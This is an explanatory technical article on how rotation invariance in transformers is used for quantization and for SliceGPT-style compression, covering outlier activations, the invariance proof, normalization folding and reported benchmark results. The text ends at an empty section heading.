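# Rotation invariance in transformers and its use in quantization and compression

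## The residual stream, its coordinates and the problem of outliers

A transformer, the neural-network design behind today's large language models, represents each token of its input (a word or a piece of one) as a vector, which is a long list of numbers. If one rotates all these vectors in the same way and adjusts the model's weights to match, the output stays the same. This property is called rotation invariance, and engineers use it to make models smaller and cheaper to run. They look for a rotation after which some of the numbers matter so little that they can be removed, or after which all of them can be rounded to a few bits with little loss of accuracy.

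### Blocks that read and add

A transformer alternates attention blocks, which move information between tokens, with feed-forward blocks, which process each token's vector separately. Each token has a running vector. Every block reads these vectors, computes something from them and adds the result back. Researchers call this running vector the residual stream. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) credits the residual stream view to Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021).

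Modern models also normalize the vector before each block reads it, an arrangement with the name "pre-norm". For Llama, Meta's family of open models, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, write one step as

h_new = h + F(RMSNorm(h)), where RMSNorm(h) = √d · h / ‖h‖

Here h is the residual stream at one token, F is the block, d is the number of entries in h, and ‖h‖ is its length. The normalization rescales every vector to length √d without changing its direction. In LLaMA-2 7B, a model with 7 billion weights that much of this research relies on, d is 4,096. An embedding table supplies the first h for each token. After the last block, a final normalization and another matrix turn h into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and these scores determine the probabilities for the next token.

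Each block only adds its output to the stream, so the stream at any depth is the starting vector plus the sum of all block outputs so far. If an early block adds a very large number, that number stays in the stream until a later block adds its negative.

### Coordinates and rotations

A vector is an arrow, and its coordinates are the numbers that describe it, one for each axis. They depend on the choice of axes, which is called a basis. An arrow in the plane that runs 3 units to the right and 4 up has coordinates (3, 4) and length 5. If we turn the axes so that the first one points along the arrow, the same arrow has coordinates (5, 0). Papers on quantization mostly call a coordinate of the residual stream a "channel", "dimension" or "feature".

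A square matrix Q is orthogonal if QQᵀ = I, which means that its transpose undoes it. Multiplication by such a matrix keeps all lengths and all angles between vectors. In the plane the orthogonal matrices are the turns about the origin and the mirror reflections; the literature calls both of them rotations, and so does the rest of this text. One example, of which larger versions matter later, is

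Q = (1/√2) · [1 1; 1 −1]

with the semicolon separating the rows. It sends (10, 0) to about (7.07, 7.07). The length is still 10, but two coordinates now share it.

In two dimensions, the vectors of many tokens form a cloud of points in the plane. If the cloud is a thin ellipse along the horizontal axis, the first coordinate is large for most points and the second is small for all of them. Rotating the ellipse by 45 degrees keeps its shape but removes this contrast between the coordinates. The unrotated cloud shows basis alignment, which means that it has special structure along individual coordinates that would not appear in a randomly chosen basis.

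In principle, nothing in a transformer's architecture should make the residual stream favor its coordinate axes. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, point out that every operation reads from or writes to the stream through a general matrix, so a model could store information along any direction. If a vector pointed in a random direction, each coordinate would typically be about 1/√d of its length, or 1/64 when d is 4,096. Trained models nevertheless have huge values in a few coordinates, which makes their activations hard to round.

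### Quantization and its step size

Quantization means storing or computing with numbers rounded to a coarse grid, so that each takes only a few bits. GPT-3's 175 billion weights take at least 350 gigabytes at the usual 16 bits each, and 4 bits would cut that to about a quarter. Quantizing the weights alone saves memory, but running the matrix multiplications in fast low-bit arithmetic also requires quantizing the activations, the numbers the model computes while it runs. The key-value cache, where attention blocks keep their results for earlier tokens, can be quantized too. The notation W4A4KV4 means that weights, activations and key-value cache are all at 4 bits, while W4A8KV16 means 4-bit weights, 8-bit activations and a 16-bit cache.

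The common scheme is symmetric quantization. For N bits, Xiao, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *SmoothQuant*, give the step between neighbouring grid points as

Δ = max|x| / (2^(N−1) − 1)

so at 4 bits the step is the largest absolute value divided by 7, and at 8 bits it is that value divided by 127. One divides each number by Δ, rounds to the nearest integer and stores the integer; multiplying by Δ recovers an approximation. When a method does only this and corrects nothing else, it is round-to-nearest, or RTN.

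Quantizing the vector (0.9, −0.5, 0.3, 0.7) to 4 bits gives a step of 0.9/7, or about 0.13. The stored integers are 7, −4, 2 and 5, and the recovered vector is roughly (0.90, −0.51, 0.26, 0.64). If the last entry is 14 instead, the step becomes 2, the first three entries round to zero, and the recovered vector is (0, 0, 0, 14). With 8 bits, the step for the same vector would be only about 0.11, and the small entries would come back as 0.88, −0.55 and 0.33. This is one reason why quantizing activations to 4 bits is so much harder than quantizing them to 8.

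An obvious defence is to use more than one step size. Activations form a table with a row for each token and a column for each channel, and the step can be set for the whole table, for each token or for each channel. If the large values always sit in the same columns, a step per channel would solve the problem, because the columns of small values would get finer steps. A step per token does little, since nearly every row contains a large value. Xiao and colleagues tested this at 8 bits on OPT-66B, an open model from Meta. Average accuracy on four standard tasks was 69.5% without quantization, 32.9% with a step per token and 69.4% with a simulated step per channel.

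Per-channel steps for activations would slow down matrix multiplication on the hardware. Each entry in the output is a sum over channels of activation times weight. A per-token step is the same for every term of that sum, so the chip can add up integers and apply the step once at the end. A per-channel step changes from term to term, so it would have to be applied inside the sum. The fast multiplication units run long unbroken sequences of integer operations, and interrupting them with a slower rescaling instruction would lose the speed that motivated the rounding. Weights can still have a separate step for each output column, because that step also factors out of the sum.

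Newer chips offer a compromise in which each small block of neighbouring entries has its own scale, as in NVFP4, Nvidia's 4-bit floating-point format. An outlier then affects only the entries in its own block, but *OCGQuant* (2026) notes that a few extreme entries can still dominate that block's scale.

### Measuring the damage

Researchers usually evaluate a compressed language model by its perplexity, which is the exponential of the average negative log probability the model gives to each actual next token in a text. Lower perplexity is better. Before compression, LLaMA-2 7B has a perplexity of 5.47 on the WikiText-2 benchmark, which means its uncertainty is on average about that of an even choice among five or six tokens. Perplexities are comparable only when measured on the same text with the same tokenization.

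Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues (2022), in *LLM.int8()*, found perplexity very sensitive to quantization damage. When they rounded each matrix to 8 bits with a single step size, perplexity rose from 12.45 to 19.08 for a model with 13 billion weights. For a model about half the size, it rose only from 13.30 to 14.59, so the larger model was the worse of the two after rounding.

### Outlier dimensions and massive activations

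Dettmers and colleagues traced this failure to coordinates of the residual stream, now called outlier dimensions, whose values are far larger than the others' on most tokens. For their analysis, they counted a coordinate as an outlier if its magnitude was at least 6 in at least a quarter of the layers and on at least 6% of token positions. In a model with 6.7 billion weights, they found about 150,000 outlier values in one sequence of 2,048 tokens, all in just six coordinates. A compression method cannot simply clip these outliers, because setting their coordinates to zero raised perplexity by 600 to 1,000%, while zeroing the same number of random coordinates raised it by about 0.1%.

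These large values appeared across all layers rather suddenly as models grew from 6 to 6.7 billion weights, which is also where 8-bit rounding began to fail. The growth was smooth when plotted against perplexity instead of size, so the apparent threshold may reflect the choice of horizontal axis more than a sudden change in the models.

Massive activations are distinct from outlier dimensions. They are far larger and occur in a few coordinates, on only a few tokens. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, count a value as massive if it exceeds 100 and is around 1,000 times the median or more. In LLaMA-2 7B they found at most four per input, in coordinates 1415 and 2533, on the first token and on the first full stop or line break. The largest was about 2,600, compared with a median of 0.2. The model also has ten outlier dimensions, by a definition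 close to that of Dettmers and colleagues, but coordinates 1415 and 2533 are not among them.

The values also hardly vary with the input, so they work like constants. Setting the four values to zero sent perplexity to infinity, while setting them to their average left it at 5.47. Something similar seems to hold for large channels that span many tokens. In one of the 1.3-billion-weight models in *Quantizing Recurrent Language Models Is Easier Than You Think* (2026), deleting the dominant channel at the input of the attention blocks raised perplexity from 15.66 to 448.70, but replacing the channel with its average over tokens raised perplexity only to 16.89.

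Sun, Canziani and colleagues report that in LLaMA-2 7B, the fourth of 64 blocks writes the massive activations, and block 62 cancels them by writing values of the opposite sign. The blocks in between add almost nothing to those coordinates. In *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026) traced the trigger to a single input coordinate of the feed-forward block that produces the activations. The position of this coordinate is fixed in each model.

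For quantization, massive activations and outlier dimensions differ mainly in how many tokens they affect. When each token has its own step, massive activations coarsen the grid only for the few tokens that contain them, while an outlier dimension coarsens it for nearly all tokens. When the whole table shares one step, a single massive activation makes the grid too coarse for every row.

Both problems persist in newer models. *OCGQuant* reports values in the hundreds at the layer inputs of Llama 3 models and around 10,000 at those of Alibaba's Qwen3 models, with the large values staying in the same channels from token to token. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) reports that some activations in Google's Gemma-3 exceed 65,536 and overflow the 16-bit floating-point format.

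Evidence is mixed on whether models can be trained without outliers. Sun, Canziani and colleagues suppressed massive activations by changing the normalization, without hurting language modelling. In *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026), however, small models with a separate, protected channel for their answers developed the outlier again inside that channel. The two experiments changed different parts of the architecture, so they don't strictly contradict each other. In any case, anyone compressing an existing model has to deal with the outliers it already has.

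### Kurtosis

Counting outliers requires a threshold such as 6 or 100, and any threshold is somewhat arbitrary. Elhage and colleagues proposed kurtosis instead, a standard measure of heavy tails. They treat the d coordinates of one token's vector as if they were samples from a distribution, compute the kurtosis and average over many tokens. For coordinates that average about zero it is

kurtosis = mean(x⁴) / (mean(x²))²

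If all entries have the same absolute size, the kurtosis is 1. Gaussian entries give 3, as does a vector in a random direction in high dimensions. If only one entry is nonzero, the kurtosis is d, which is 4,096 for LLaMA-2 7B. *SpinQuant* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) reports values above 200 at the input of many layers of that model, and about 3 at all of them after a random rotation. A very high kurtosis means that a few entries determine the rounding step for all the others, but a low one does not guarantee good rounding.

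### Older remedies, and what rotation does instead

Two remedies from 2022 are now mainly of historical interest. SmoothQuant divides each activation channel by a constant, chosen using calibration data (sample text run through the model), and multiplies the matching weights by the same constant. This shifts part of the difficulty of quantization from the activations to the weights. LLM.int8() multiplies the outlier dimensions in 16 bits and the others in 8.

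Both methods kept models accurate at 8 bits. Xiao and colleagues objected that the split in LLM.int8() is hard to run efficiently, but their own method, SmoothQuant, does not stay accurate at 4 bits. *QuaRot* (Ashkboos, Mohtashami and colleagues, 2024) lists a perplexity of 83.12 for LLaMA-2 7B with 4-bit SmoothQuant, compared with 5.47 for the original model.

Rotation keeps every channel at the same precision and mixes the channels so that each carries part of the large value. Multiplying the earlier example, (0.9, −0.5, 0.3, 14), by a four-dimensional version of the matrix Q above, whose entries are all ½ or −½, gives (7.35, −6.15, −6.95, 7.55). The vector's length is unchanged, but its largest entry is now 7.55, so the 4-bit step falls from 2 to about 1.08. After rounding and rotating back, the total squared error is 0.37, compared with 1.15 for direct rounding. The gain is modest because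 rotation can shrink a lone outlier by at most a factor of two in four dimensions, compared with a factor of 64 in 4,096 dimensions.

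## Why a transformer can be rotated without changing its output

Spreading an outlier over many coordinates helps only if the model still works afterwards. A trained weight matrix fits a particular set of coordinates, so feeding it a rotated vector would normally produce useless output. Building the opposite rotation into the matrix prevents this. Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024) proved in *SliceGPT* that this works throughout a transformer and named the property computational invariance.

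### The theorem

Let the residual stream at one token be a row vector x with d entries, so a weight matrix W maps it to xW. Inside each block, reading matrices take the normalized stream as input, and writing matrices produce the output that the block adds back to the stream.

In a Llama attention block, three reading matrices turn each token's vector into a query, a key and a value. For each token, dot products between queries and keys determine the weights in an average of the tokens' values, and a writing matrix maps that average back to the stream. The feed-forward block has two reading matrices, "gate" and "up", and one writing matrix, "down".

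Under the theorem, the following replacements leave the model's output unchanged for any orthogonal d × d matrix Q, provided that normalization only divides each vector by its length. The middle column follows the Llama-style walk-through in *DFRot* (2024).

| Part of the model | Weights in a Llama model | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding table | W_embd | W_embd Q |
| Reading matrices | W_q, W_k, W_v, W_gate, W_up | QᵀW |
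| Writing matrices | W_o, W_down | WQ |
| Output head | W_head | QᵀW_head |

A bias b on a writing matrix becomes bQ, while biases on reading matrices and the output head don't change. Since Q has d(d−1)/2 free parameters, LLaMA-2 7B belongs to a continuous family of models that have different weights but behave the same, with about 8.4 million degrees of freedom.

### One token through one block

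The proof follows a token through the network. Suppose that at some depth the token's vector is x in the original model and xQ in the rotated model. This is true at the start, because each row of the embedding table has been multiplied by Q.

**Normalization.** The squared length of xQ is xQQᵀxᵀ = xxᵀ, the same as for x, so dividing by the length gives norm(xQ) = norm(x)Q. Implementations add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. The equality still holds because the denominator depends only on the length. *GLF-Q* (Sun, Liang et al., 2026) includes this constant in its proof.

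**Reading.** The reading matrix is now QᵀW, so the result is norm(x)Q · QᵀW = norm(x)W. The two rotations cancel.

The block's next operations start from the same numbers in the original and rotated models, so the attention scores, softmax outputs and activation function outputs are identical. The rotation Q therefore need not commute with the nonlinearity, as Thrash, Chen and Kolouri (2026) emphasize in *Output-Aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models*.

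**Writing.** If the original block writes z = aW, where a is the vector inside the block, the rotated one writes aWQ = zQ.

**Residual addition.** The new stream is xQ + zQ = (x + z)Q, which is again the original stream times Q.

The same argument applies to every later block. The output head then receives norm(x)Q and multiplies it by QᵀW_head, which gives the original next-token scores.

For example, suppose d = 2, x = (3, 4), the reading weight is w = (1, 2), and Q = (1/√2) · [1 1; 1 −1] as before. The original model divides x by its length, 5, to get (0.6, 0.8), then multiplies by w to get 0.6 · 1 + 0.8 · 2 = 2.2. In the rotated model, the stream is xQ, about (4.95, −0.71), which also has length 5. Dividing by 5 gives about (0.99, −0.14), the new reading weight is about (2.12, −0.71), and their product is again 2.2.

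For reading and writing alone, any invertible matrix could replace Q, as long as its inverse replaced Qᵀ. Normalization also requires lengths to stay the same, which limits the choice to orthogonal matrices.

### Folding in the gains

The theorem's normalization is simpler than the RMSNorm in trained models. It omits the factor √d, which is harmless because multiplying by a constant commutes with any matrix. It also omits the gains, the learned numbers that RMSNorm multiplies the coordinates by after dividing by the length. This scaling depends on the choice of coordinates because each coordinate has its own gain.

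With gains (2, 1), the original model in the example scales (0.6, 0.8) to (1.2, 0.8) and computes 1.2 + 1.6 = 2.8. If the rotated model keeps the same gains, it scales (0.99, −0.14) to (1.98, −0.14) and computes 4.3. This is wrong because the gain of 2 should scale only the first original coordinate, but the first rotated coordinate mixes both original ones. The correct operation is to multiply the rotated vector by the full matrix [1.5 0.5; 0.5 1.5], which a list of two gains cannot represent.

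Multiplying the gains into the reading weights before rotating solves this. Each reading matrix W becomes diag(γ)W, where γ is the list of gains, and the normalization no longer applies any gains. In the example, the weight (1, 2) becomes (2, 2), which Qᵀ turns into (2.83, 0), and the rotated model computes 0.99 · 2.83 = 2.8. The gains of the final normalization are multiplied into the output head in the same way.

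Some models save memory by using the transposed embedding table as their output head. Folding puts the gains into the head but not the embedding, so these models must then store two separate matrices. Rotation alone would preserve the sharing, since the transpose of the rotated embedding, W_embd Q, is the rotated head, QᵀW_embdᵀ.

*Astro* (2026) objects that folding departs from the standard architecture and so forces engineers to redo optimizations in the software that runs the model. This seems overstated for the gains, because the folded model can run in the unmodified code with every gain set to 1.

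*Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* (2026) proves that without folding, if the gains distinguish every pair of coordinates, the only admissible orthogonal matrices are those that reorder coordinates and flip signs, with the gains reordered to match. These matrices can't spread an outlier across coordinates because they don't change the size of any value.

Folding also requires gains that are fixed in advance. Transformers for image generation often use adaptive normalization, which recomputes the gains at each generation step from that step's conditions. *KroQuant* (2026), which studies such models, lists adaptive LayerNorm and adaptive RMSNorm among the normalizations that no rotation of their input can pass through.

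### Converting LayerNorm

Some models, including OPT, use LayerNorm instead of RMSNorm. LayerNorm subtracts the average of a vector's d entries from each entry, divides by the standard deviation, applies gains and adds a learned offset. Subtracting the average is the same as multiplying by

M = I − (1/d) · 11ᵀ

where 1 is a column of d ones. This removes the part of the vector that points along the all-ones direction. A rotation generally moves that part to some other direction, where LayerNorm no longer removes it.

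In the example, subtracting the average turns (3, 4) into (−0.5, 0.5). After the remaining normalization, with no gains, the weight (1, 2) gives an output of about 0.71. The rotated vector (4.95, −0.71) has an average of 2.12, and subtracting it gives (2.83, −2.83). After the same normalization, the rotated weight gives an output of 2.0 instead of 0.71.

Ashkboos and colleagues avoid this by subtracting the average earlier. Because the stream is a running sum, subtracting each term's average before adding gives the same result as subtracting the average from the finished sum. So they replace the embedding table by W_embd M and every writing matrix W by WM, and change the writing biases in the same way. The stream then has an average of zero at every depth, so LayerNorm no longer needs to subtract it. The rest of a pre-norm model is unaffected, because every block reads the stream through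 a LayerNorm that would have removed the average anyway.

The gains fold into the reading matrices as before, and an offset β becomes an additional bias βW. The only remaining operation is division by the length, to which the theorem applies. In the example, rotating the centred vector (−0.5, 0.5) gives (0, −0.71), and the rotated weight then produces the correct value, 0.71. Anything else that enters the stream must also be centred. In vision transformers, for instance, Sun, Liang and colleagues centre the position embeddings and the special token that collects information for classification.

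Gong, Zazo and colleagues (2026), in *ARO*, rotated a randomly initialized transformer with about one million weights. When they left LayerNorm unconverted, the largest change in next-token probabilities was very small. This may be partly because a vector in a random direction has only about 1/√d of its length along the all-ones direction, so subtracting the average barely changes it. *Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm* (2024) reports that the hidden vectors of trained RMSNorm models are also orthogonal to that direction, although these models never subtract an average.

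Still, this is weak evidence for skipping the step in a trained LayerNorm model. LayerNorm always removes the average, so training does not constrain it and it could be large. *KroQuant* compared the output of LayerNorm with and without a random rotation and found deviations of order 1 in individual entries. The conversion is exact and adds no computation at run time, so there is little reason to leave it out.

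### Why all layers share one rotation

The residual addition in the proof works only if both terms are rotated by the same matrix. If the stream is xQ₁ and the block adds zQ₂, their sum is not a rotated version of x + z. Since every block adds to the same stream, the embedding, all the blocks and the output head must use the same Q.

One can still change the rotation from Q₁ to Q₂ between blocks by multiplying the stream by Q₁ᵀQ₂ on the residual path, because xQ₁ · Q₁ᵀQ₂ = xQ₂. The residual path has no weights to merge this matrix into, so the model has to do an extra d × d multiplication for every token each time the rotation changes. In LLaMA-2 7B, the extra matrix is as large as an attention block's output projection. SliceGPT uses a different rotation for each block despite the extra computation, because the best directions to delete differ from block to block.

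Gong and colleagues also tested mismatched rotations. The predictions of their small RMSNorm model showed essentially no change when all the weight matrices shared one rotation. The predictions shifted significantly when each matrix received its own random rotation, though much less than when the matrices received arbitrary invertible transformations. Because the model was untrained, the size of these shifts is a poor guide to what would happen in a trained language model, where later blocks rely on information carried by the directions.

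### Where the freedom ends

Large values make rounding difficult inside the blocks as well as in the residual stream. Inside the blocks, the possible rotations depend on the operations between one matrix and the next. Engineers can multiply some rotations into the weights beforehand. These are called fused rotations, and they add no computation at run time. An online rotation is one that the model has to carry out during inference. Researchers call the rotations at the four main places R1 to R4.

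| Place | Label | What one can fuse |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream | R1 | Any rotation, shared by all layers |
| Values within an attention head | R2 | Any rotation, chosen separately for each layer and value head |
| Queries and keys with rotary encoding | R3 | Only turns and rescalings within pairs of coordinates |
| Input of the down-projection | R4 | Only reordering and, in some designs, rescaling |

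**Values and outputs.** Each attention head computes a table P of attention weights, uses it to average the value vectors V, and multiplies the result by its own part of the output matrix, W_O. Its contribution to the stream is PVW_O. For any orthogonal matrix R of the head's size,

P(VR)(RᵀW_O) = PVW_O

so R can go into the value matrix and Rᵀ into the output matrix. The attention weights do not interfere, since P mixes tokens while R mixes the coordinates within each token. This freedom is independent of the rotation of the stream, and no residual addition ties the layers together, so *ConQuR* (2026) learns a different R2 for each attention block.

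Because no normalization comes between these two matrices, any invertible matrix would work in place of R, as *Toward Manifest Relationality in Transformers via Symmetry Reduction* (2026) points out. A rotation has the practical advantage that undoing it cannot magnify rounding errors.

A rotation of the attention values must act on each head separately. LLaMA-2 7B, for example, has 32 heads of 128 coordinates in each attention block, and a rotation across all 4,096 would mix the values of different heads. Head 1 would then apply its attention weights to some of head 2's values, which the original model never does. Many newer models save memory by having several query heads share one value head. In that case, as *GaugeQuant* (2026) notes, all heads in the group must also share one rotation.

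**Queries and keys.** An attention score is the dot product qkᵀ of a query and a key. Rotating both by the same R leaves the score unchanged, because qRRᵀkᵀ = qkᵀ. Sun, Liang and colleagues use this invariance in vision transformers. But most current language models encode word order with rotary position encoding (RoPE), which is applied between the reading matrices and the dot product. RoPE groups each head's coordinates into pairs and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position, at a different rate for each pair.

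The score then becomes qTkᵀ, where T is a rotation that depends only on the distance between the two tokens. Fusing R into the query and key matrices makes it qRTRᵀkᵀ, which equals the original score at every distance only if RT = TR. *MeRoTune* (2026) derives this condition for merging models and warns that a transformation chosen without regard to it distorts the effect of distance. A check only at distance zero would miss the error, because T is the identity there and the rotations cancel as before.

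*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) derives which transformations of the queries and keys remain possible with rotary position embeddings. If every pair of coordinates rotates at a different speed, one can only turn and rescale each pair independently. For a head with 128 coordinates, that leaves 64 angles and 64 scale factors, compared with 8,128 parameters for an unrestricted rotation. *GaugeQuant* ignores the angles on the grounds that there are too few to suppress outliers. This is plausible, since turning a pair can spread a large value over only two coordinates, which shrinks it by at most a factor of √2. *FPTQuant* (2025) uses both the angles and the scale factors and fuses them into the query and key weights. The scale factors can shrink a large pair of key coordinates by enlarging the matching pair in the queries.

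Some models also normalize queries and keys, with gains, before applying RoPE. According to *WUSH-KV* (2026), if those gains stay fixed, the only changes that can be fused into the weights are sign flips of whole pairs, which don't help quantization because they leave every magnitude unchanged. Queries and keys can still be rotated without restriction after RoPE, but the rotation has to be applied during inference, as in QuaRot.

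**Feed-forward hidden units.** Between its reading and writing matrices, a feed-forward block applies a nonlinear function to each hidden coordinate separately. ReLU, for example, replaces negative numbers with zero, so it turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). If we first rotate (1, −1) by Q, we get (0, 1.41), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0).

Llama models also multiply the gate and up vectors entry by entry, and this product depends on the coordinates too, which is another obstacle to rotation. One can still reorder the hidden units, because each undergoes the same operation. With ReLU, one can also rescale each unit by a positive factor, but *Astro* notes that the smoother SiLU and GELU used in modern models do not allow this. Gated blocks still allow a form of rescaling. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) multiplies one column of the up matrix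 by a constant, divides the matching row of the down matrix by it, and leaves the gate matrix unchanged. To rotate the input of the down-projection, one can fuse Rᵀ into the down matrix, but the model has to apply R to the activations during inference.

Even the residual stream can be rotated in far fewer ways if a model normalizes a block's output, with gains, before adding it to the stream. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026) lists Gemma 2, Gemma 4, OLMo 2 and Olmo 3.1 as models that do this. If u is the output of the writing matrix and γ holds the gains, the block adds norm(u)diag(γ). A model rotated by Q would have to add norm(u)diag(γ)Q, but fusing Q into the writing matrix gives norm(u)Q diag(γ) instead. The two agree for every Q only if all gains are equal.

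When a norm's output is added directly to the residual stream, its gains cannot be folded forward as in a pre-norm model, because no matrix follows the norm to absorb them. Folding them backward into the writing matrix also fails, because it would change the length by which the norm divides. Rotating such a model exactly requires an additional matrix at run time after each of these norms.

The same obstacle appeared in the paper's own experiments, which try to remove a model's tendency to refuse requests by deleting one direction from everything the blocks write. In the four models with such norms, deleting the direction from the matrices that write to the stream did not fully remove it, because the gains partly restored it. The original transformer instead normalizes after the residual addition, so its gains act on the stream itself, and accounting for them would require a matrix on the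 residual path.

### What "the same output" means on a computer

The theorem holds exactly for real numbers. A computer rounds after nearly every operation, and a rotated model performs its operations on different numbers, so the results differ slightly. *KroQuant* applied a random rotation to 32 vectors with 64 entries, normalized them without gains and rotated them back. The largest deviation from the unrotated result was 1.7 × 10⁻⁶, about what is expected from 32-bit arithmetic.

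Language models usually store their weights in 16 bits, so after multiplying the rotation matrix Q into a weight matrix, one has to round the new entries to 16 bits again. This shifts a number by at most about 0.05% of its value in FP16 and 0.4% in BF16. Symmetric 4-bit rounding can shift a number by up to about 7% of the largest absolute value in its group.

Such small errors should hardly affect perplexity, but they can change generated text. When two candidate tokens have almost equal scores, a tiny difference may change which one the model picks, and the rest of the text can then diverge. Checking that a rotation is correct therefore means comparing scores or perplexity within a tolerance, rather than expecting identical text.

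Precision also matters when calculating Q. SliceGPT computes its rotations from eigenvectors, normally in 64-bit arithmetic. When Ashkboos and colleagues switched to 32 bits and deleted 30% of the directions in LLaMA-2 70B, perplexity was 8.75, compared with 5.42 for 64 bits with the same amount of calibration data. The difference reflects more than the effect of rotation, because inaccurate eigenvectors also lead the method to delete the wrong directions.

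Rotation preserves the function a model computes at full precision, but this invariance does not extend to procedures that treat weights or activations one entry at a time. Rounding a matrix to 4 bits and then rotating it gives a different result from rotating first and then rounding, as does deleting the smallest entries before rather than after rotation. Two versions of a model that produce the same output for every input can therefore differ greatly in quality after compression.

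## Deleting residual-stream dimensions: SliceGPT

SliceGPT makes a model smaller by shortening its residual stream. If the stream of LLaMA-2 7B had 3,072 entries instead of 4,096, every matrix that reads from it or writes to it would lose a quarter of its rows or columns. Deleting entries in the original coordinates works very badly. Ashkboos and colleagues tried removing the rows or columns with the smallest norm as a baseline, but perplexity on WikiText-2 rose into the thousands after they removed just a few. They dropped this baseline from their comparison and give no table for it. Even small columns in the original coordinates evidently mattered, so SliceGPT rotates the stream first and then deletes the entries that have become small.

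### From principal components to smaller matrices

The rotation comes from principal component analysis (PCA), a standard way to find the directions along which a cloud of points extends furthest. SliceGPT goes through the model from the first block to the last and does the following at each one:

1. Run calibration text through the model and collect the normalized vectors that the block reads, one per token, as the rows of a table X.
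2. Compute the d × d matrix C = XᵀX, which records how strongly each pair of coordinates varies together.
3. Find the eigenvectors of C, sort them by decreasing eigenvalue and use them as the columns of Q.
4. Multiply Q into the weights on both sides of the stream, as computational invariance allows.
5. Delete the last k coordinates, which means deleting k rows of each reading matrix and k columns of each writing matrix.
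6. Pass the calibration text through the shortened model to get the vectors for the next block.

Each eigenvalue of C is the sum of the vectors' squared components along the corresponding eigenvector. SliceGPT does not subtract the average vector before computing C, so "variance" here means the average squared component. Since the vectors are normalized, a token with a massive activation counts no more than any other token.

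Suppose the calibration text has only two tokens, with vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3). They have the same length, so we can skip the normalization. Then C = [25 24; 24 25] has eigenvalues 49 and 1, and its eigenvectors are the columns of Q from the earlier examples. The rotated vectors are about (4.95, −0.71) and (4.95, 0.71). Deleting the second coordinate and rotating back gives (3.5, 3.5) for both tokens, with a total squared error of 1, which is the eigenvalue of the deleted direction. Deleting the second coordinate without rotating would cause an error of 4² + 3² = 25. PCA always finds the directions whose deletion causes the smallest total squared error in the vectors.

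Step 4 is exact, and all the degradation comes from step 5. *IrekoGPT* (Moriello, Buzzega and colleagues, 2026) applied the rotations to four models without deleting anything. Perplexity changed by at most 0.03 (from 16.71 to 16.74, for Qwen3-1.7B).

Experiments by Moriello and colleagues also show why step 6 matters. Deleting directions early in the model changes the vectors that later blocks receive. When they computed all rotations on the full model and then deleted 25% of the directions, LLaMA-2 7B had a perplexity of 8.62, compared with 7.50 for ordinary SliceGPT. But their variant lets one stored model run at several widths, because the coordinates are already in order of size. Computing the rotations from a mixture of widths lowered perplexity to 7.98.

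SliceGPT reduces only the width of the residual stream. The attention heads and feed-forward hidden layers keep their full size, so cutting that width by 25% turns a 4,096 × 4,096 query matrix into a 3,072 × 4,096 one.

### The cost of a separate rotation for each block

Ashkboos and colleagues planned to use one rotation for the whole model but found that the vectors at different blocks were not aligned. SliceGPT therefore uses a separate rotation for each block, so it needs the extra matrices on the residual path to convert from one rotation to the next. Deletion removes rows and columns from these matrices, but the model still has to store them.

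Cutting the stream's width by 25% removes about 1.7 billion of LLaMA-2 7B's 6.7 billion weights. Each of the 64 blocks then needs a 3,072 × 3,072 residual matrix, with about 9.4 million entries. Together these add back 0.6 billion weights, so the net saving is about 16%. *ProcrustesGPT* (Grishina, Gorbunov and Rakhuba, 2025) reports the same figure. For LLaMA-2 70B, Ashkboos and colleagues state that 30% slicing leaves about 51.6 billion weights, a saving of roughly a quarter. The slicing percentages below refer to the width of the stream, so they overstate the reduction in model size.

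### Results in 2024

Ashkboos and colleagues compared SliceGPT with 2:4 sparsity, which sets two of every four neighbouring weights to zero. Some Nvidia chips can use this pattern to run faster. The researchers chose which weights to remove with SparseGPT, a pruning method from 2023. The table gives perplexity on WikiText-2.

| Model | Original | SliceGPT, 25% | SliceGPT, 30% | SparseGPT, 2:4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
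| LLaMA-2 7B | 5.47 | 7.24 | 8.12 | 8.69 |
| LLaMA-2 70B | 3.32 | 4.60 | 5.05 | 4.98 |
| OPT 66B | 9.33 | 9.68 | 9.85 | 10.22 |

At 25%, SliceGPT has lower perplexity than 2:4 sparsity for all three models. However, 2:4 sparsity removes half of the weights in the matrices it treats, so the two methods don't compress by the same amount. Speed is a better basis for comparison. For the matrix multiplications in one layer of LLaMA-2 70B, both methods were 1.32 times as fast as the original. For LLaMA-2 7B, 2:4 sparsity was 1.48 times as fast and SliceGPT 1.33 times. These timings leave out the residual matrices, which only SliceGPT needs, so they somewhat overstate its speed.

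Ashkboos and colleagues also timed whole models. With 25% slicing, LLaMA-2 70B ran on five 24 GB consumer GPUs instead of seven, and the time per token fell from 252 to 215 milliseconds. Multiplying the time by the number of GPUs gives 61% of the original compute, although the figure in the abstract is 64%. On 40 GB A100s, the model needed three GPUs instead of four, and compute fell to 66% of the original. Most of the saving came from using fewer GPUs, since each token took only 12 to 15% less time. Ashkboos and colleagues caution that more efficient serving software could help the original model more than the sliced one.

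According to the abstract, OPT 66B and LLaMA-2 70B keep 99% of their original accuracy after 25% slicing, and Phi-2, a Microsoft model with 2.8 billion weights, keeps 90%. These figures are averages over five common-sense and science question sets. The LLaMA-2 70B and Phi-2 figures were measured after recovery fine-tuning, a short round of extra training that follows slicing. Without it, they keep 96% and 87%, respectively.

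Even these lower figures depend on the calibration data. They come from slicing with Alpaca, a collection of instructions and responses. When WikiText-2 is used for calibration, without fine-tuning, the averages in the paper's appendix work out to 91% for LLaMA-2 70B and 75% for Phi-2. Ashkboos and colleagues saw a similar gap after fine-tuning and attribute it to Alpaca's resemblance to the test questions.

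### Other calibration text and newer models

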